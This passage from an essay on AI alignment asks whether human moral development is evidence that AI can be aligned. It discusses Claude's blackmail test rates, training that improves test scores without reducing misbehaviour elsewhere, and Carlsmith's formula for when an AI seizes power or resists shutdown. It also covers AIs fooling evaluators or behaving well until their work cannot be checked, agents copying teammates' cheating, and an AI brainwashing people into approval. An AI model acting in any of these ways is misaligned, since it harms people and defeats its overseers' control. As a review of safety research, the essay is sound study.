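| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
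| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result from training on advice is the most interesting because the advice hardly resembled the tests, since users faced the dilemmas and Claude only helped them think. The quality of Claude's reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

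These results support the optimists, since a small amount of well-chosen training changed how the model behaved in very different situations. Sonnet 4 also couldn't have read about the tests during pretraining, because Anthropic hadn't yet published them. But training on close imitations of the tests improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in a separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

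Kutasov and colleagues think that training on the test probably fixes the behavior it measures without fixing the underlying problem. People can learn just as narrowly. Milgram's participants had learned not to hurt others, but they hadn't learned to refuse when a scientist in a laboratory told them to do it.

### The tools or the drives

Pope and Belrose reason that if crude tools work on children, more precise ones should work better on AI. That follows only if the tools are the main reason children become prosocial adults. If Byrnes is right that inborn drives matter more than parenting, AI systems lack the most important cause of the human result, and developers have no reason to expect more precise tools to work without it.

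Copying the drives might not be enough either. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, points out in another comment that the drives evolved to work within ordinary human experience, which includes having a human body, growing up over many years and playing with other children. Herd doubts that the same drives would produce good values under a very different kind of training, or that those values would hold up in situations people rarely meet.

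People may learn to value cooperation with each other because they deal with many others about as capable as themselves. Marks suggests that if AI learned the same way from dealing mostly with other AIs, it might come to care about AIs and not about us. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing whom an AI deals with in training, but they have less control once millions of agents work together. In Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied their teammates' cheating. This shows that other agents can be a strong influence, but not that an AI would come to care about them.

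Belrose's general reply is that direct optimisation should work on almost any kind of AI, even one that resembles neither a language model nor a child, as long as developers can adjust its circuitry and don't have to rely on rewards and punishments. Byrnes objects that a brain-like AI could reach a dangerous idea by thinking, without any new input. Belrose answers that developers could interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself in plain language or restore an earlier version. Byrnes also says that an AI that keeps learning would change slightly even after reading a news article, so earlier tests might no longer apply. Belrose would let it keep learning during the tests.

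This is a good answer to Herd, but it makes the human evidence almost irrelevant, because whether direct optimisation works on any architecture doesn't depend on whether most people turn out decent. Developers still need something to optimise for, and the approval of evaluators whom an AI can fool is a poor choice.

The human evidence is also limited because children grow up to be about as capable as their parents, whereas Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control a more capable one. Even if each step had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that 20 in a row succeeded would be only 82% (0.99²⁰). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the plan works if every generation is truly aligned with the one before. It may fail if developers only monitor each generation well enough to prevent a catastrophe, because the AIs could behave well until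 their work became too hard for people to check.

### Was human kindness an accident?

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that evolution could have solved our ancestors' problems without making anyone kind. Kindness presumably helped people form alliances and win trust, but a reputation for honesty might have done the same. Kindness can also vary in many ways, such as how long patience lasts and which sorts of cheating cause offence, and a mind that differed from ours in these ways might not seem kind to us. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that human friendship, romantic love and family love happened to blur into general goodwill.

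Much of Soares's argument is about evolution, which Pope considers a poor model for AI training. A language model doesn't have to develop kindness from scratch, because it learns from the writing of people who already value it. Soares also suggests that people feel each other's pain because they use the same mental processes to understand themselves and others, and that an AI with a different design might not feel it. This is less convincing for language models, whose internal processes developed largely by predicting what people write.

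His argument about reflection is harder to answer. An AI might notice that it cares about a person in front of its camera but not about people far away. Singer hoped that people who noticed this inconsistency in themselves would start to care about distant strangers, but an AI could also resolve it by ceasing to care about anyone. Anthropic's tests can't rule this out, because they measure how a model acts in a particular scenario, not what it would value after thinking at length about its own motives.

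### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith thinks an AI can be safe without caring about people the way a kind person does. He finds it plausible that AI motives will turn out to be strange, and accepts that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the future. But he wants developers to build AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, for instance by seizing power or resisting shutdown. Such an AI can have odd motives and still be safe, as long as it refuses to go rogue in the situations it actually meets. Image classifiers similarly make mistakes no person would make, yet can be reliable enough to use.

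The refusal should work like a strict rule against lying. A person with such a rule asks only whether a statement would be a lie, and won't tell one even to avoid telling five later. Carlsmith describes an AI's decision in terms of its ambition, its inhibitions, its fear of failure and its satisfaction with the alternatives. In a simple formula based on these, the AI goes rogue if:

p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S

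A is how much the AI wants the power it could gain, and p is its chance of success. F is how much it would mind failing, I is its reluctance to go rogue at all, and S is the value of its best permitted option. Suppose A is 10, F is 4, I is 5 and S is 1. With a 50% chance of success, going rogue is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 − 5 = −2 to the AI, which is less than S, so it behaves. If success is certain, going rogue is worth 10 − 5 = 5, which is more than S, so it goes rogue. Developers could prevent this by raising I above 9, by making the AI less ambitious, or by limiting its opportunities. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for an AI, in which case even a little ambition is enough to make it go rogue.

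If Carlsmith is right, the share of people who grow up kind matters less than how often people refuse to break a rule when breaking it would benefit them. The leaders in Bendahan's study did badly on that measure once they had more power. An AI's refusals could also fail if it found a harmful plan that no rule covered, and strange motives would make such gaps harder to predict. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power.

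### Ordinary values with extraordinary power

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, argued in 2021 that an AI that always followed instructions might be dangerous even when ordinary people controlled it. He thinks most people adopt whatever morality earns them status in their group, and then treat it as obvious fact. Many alignment researchers, he believes, wrongly imagine that people are unsure about morality and eager to improve their views by reasoning. Part of him fears many futures with aligned AI more than one in which AI destroys all life.

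David Althaus warns that people who want outsiders to suffer could use future technology to do enormous harm. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some people are sociopaths and sadists.

AI could make generosity require little sacrifice, but it would also make cruelty easier. If AI makes someone 1,000 times richer and they give 1% of their wealth to strangers, the strangers get ten times that person's original fortune. Few people in Böhm's studies seemed to want outsiders to be worse off, but those few controlled only small sums of money, and someone with an army could do far more harm. Another proposal is to give each person a private world and forbid them to simulate existing people without consent, but Dai wonders whether they would fill those worlds with imaginary enemies to punish.

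### Keeping only the friendly rewards

Byrnes hopes to copy the better parts of human nature into AI and leave out the rest. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he traces much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists to whether powerful future AI will have something like approval reward. He thinks people and today's language models have it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers how programmers might add it to an AI that learns the way the brain does.

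He would include sympathy and approval, but omit the pleasure people take in enemies' suffering and in picking fights with them. One way to do this would be to stop f, the friend-or-enemy setting in the social reward formula a × f × p, from falling below zero. An enemy's pain would then give the AI no pleasure, which could prevent cruelty. But if f were exactly zero, the AI would be indifferent to that pain.

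Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. A desire for approval could make it proud of respecting people's wishes, but an AI that cared only about approval might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes therefore wants to balance the two rewards, but doesn't know how strong each should be. He also worries that an AI with both rewards might obey social norms while gradually changing them until people accepted the heroin. A far-sighted AI that took pride in its conduct might notice this and stop.

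To build these rewards, programmers would first need to identify the AI's concepts of human emotions, so that the reward function could respond to them. The AI might learn sympathy by watching videos of people, and a desire for approval by talking to them. Programmers could also choose whom the AI admired, which parents can't do with their teenagers. But the AI could win people's approval by seeming honest, which is easier to learn than being honest.

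Byrnes would rather start with a desire unrelated to approval. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and may then take pride in being a connoisseur. An AI that hated confusion might similarly admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride in being clear and honest. Byrnes bases this partly on his own temperament and concedes that the plan looks convoluted. He assumes that several groups could build brain-like AI within a year or two of the first group, and thinks this would probably end in human extinction.
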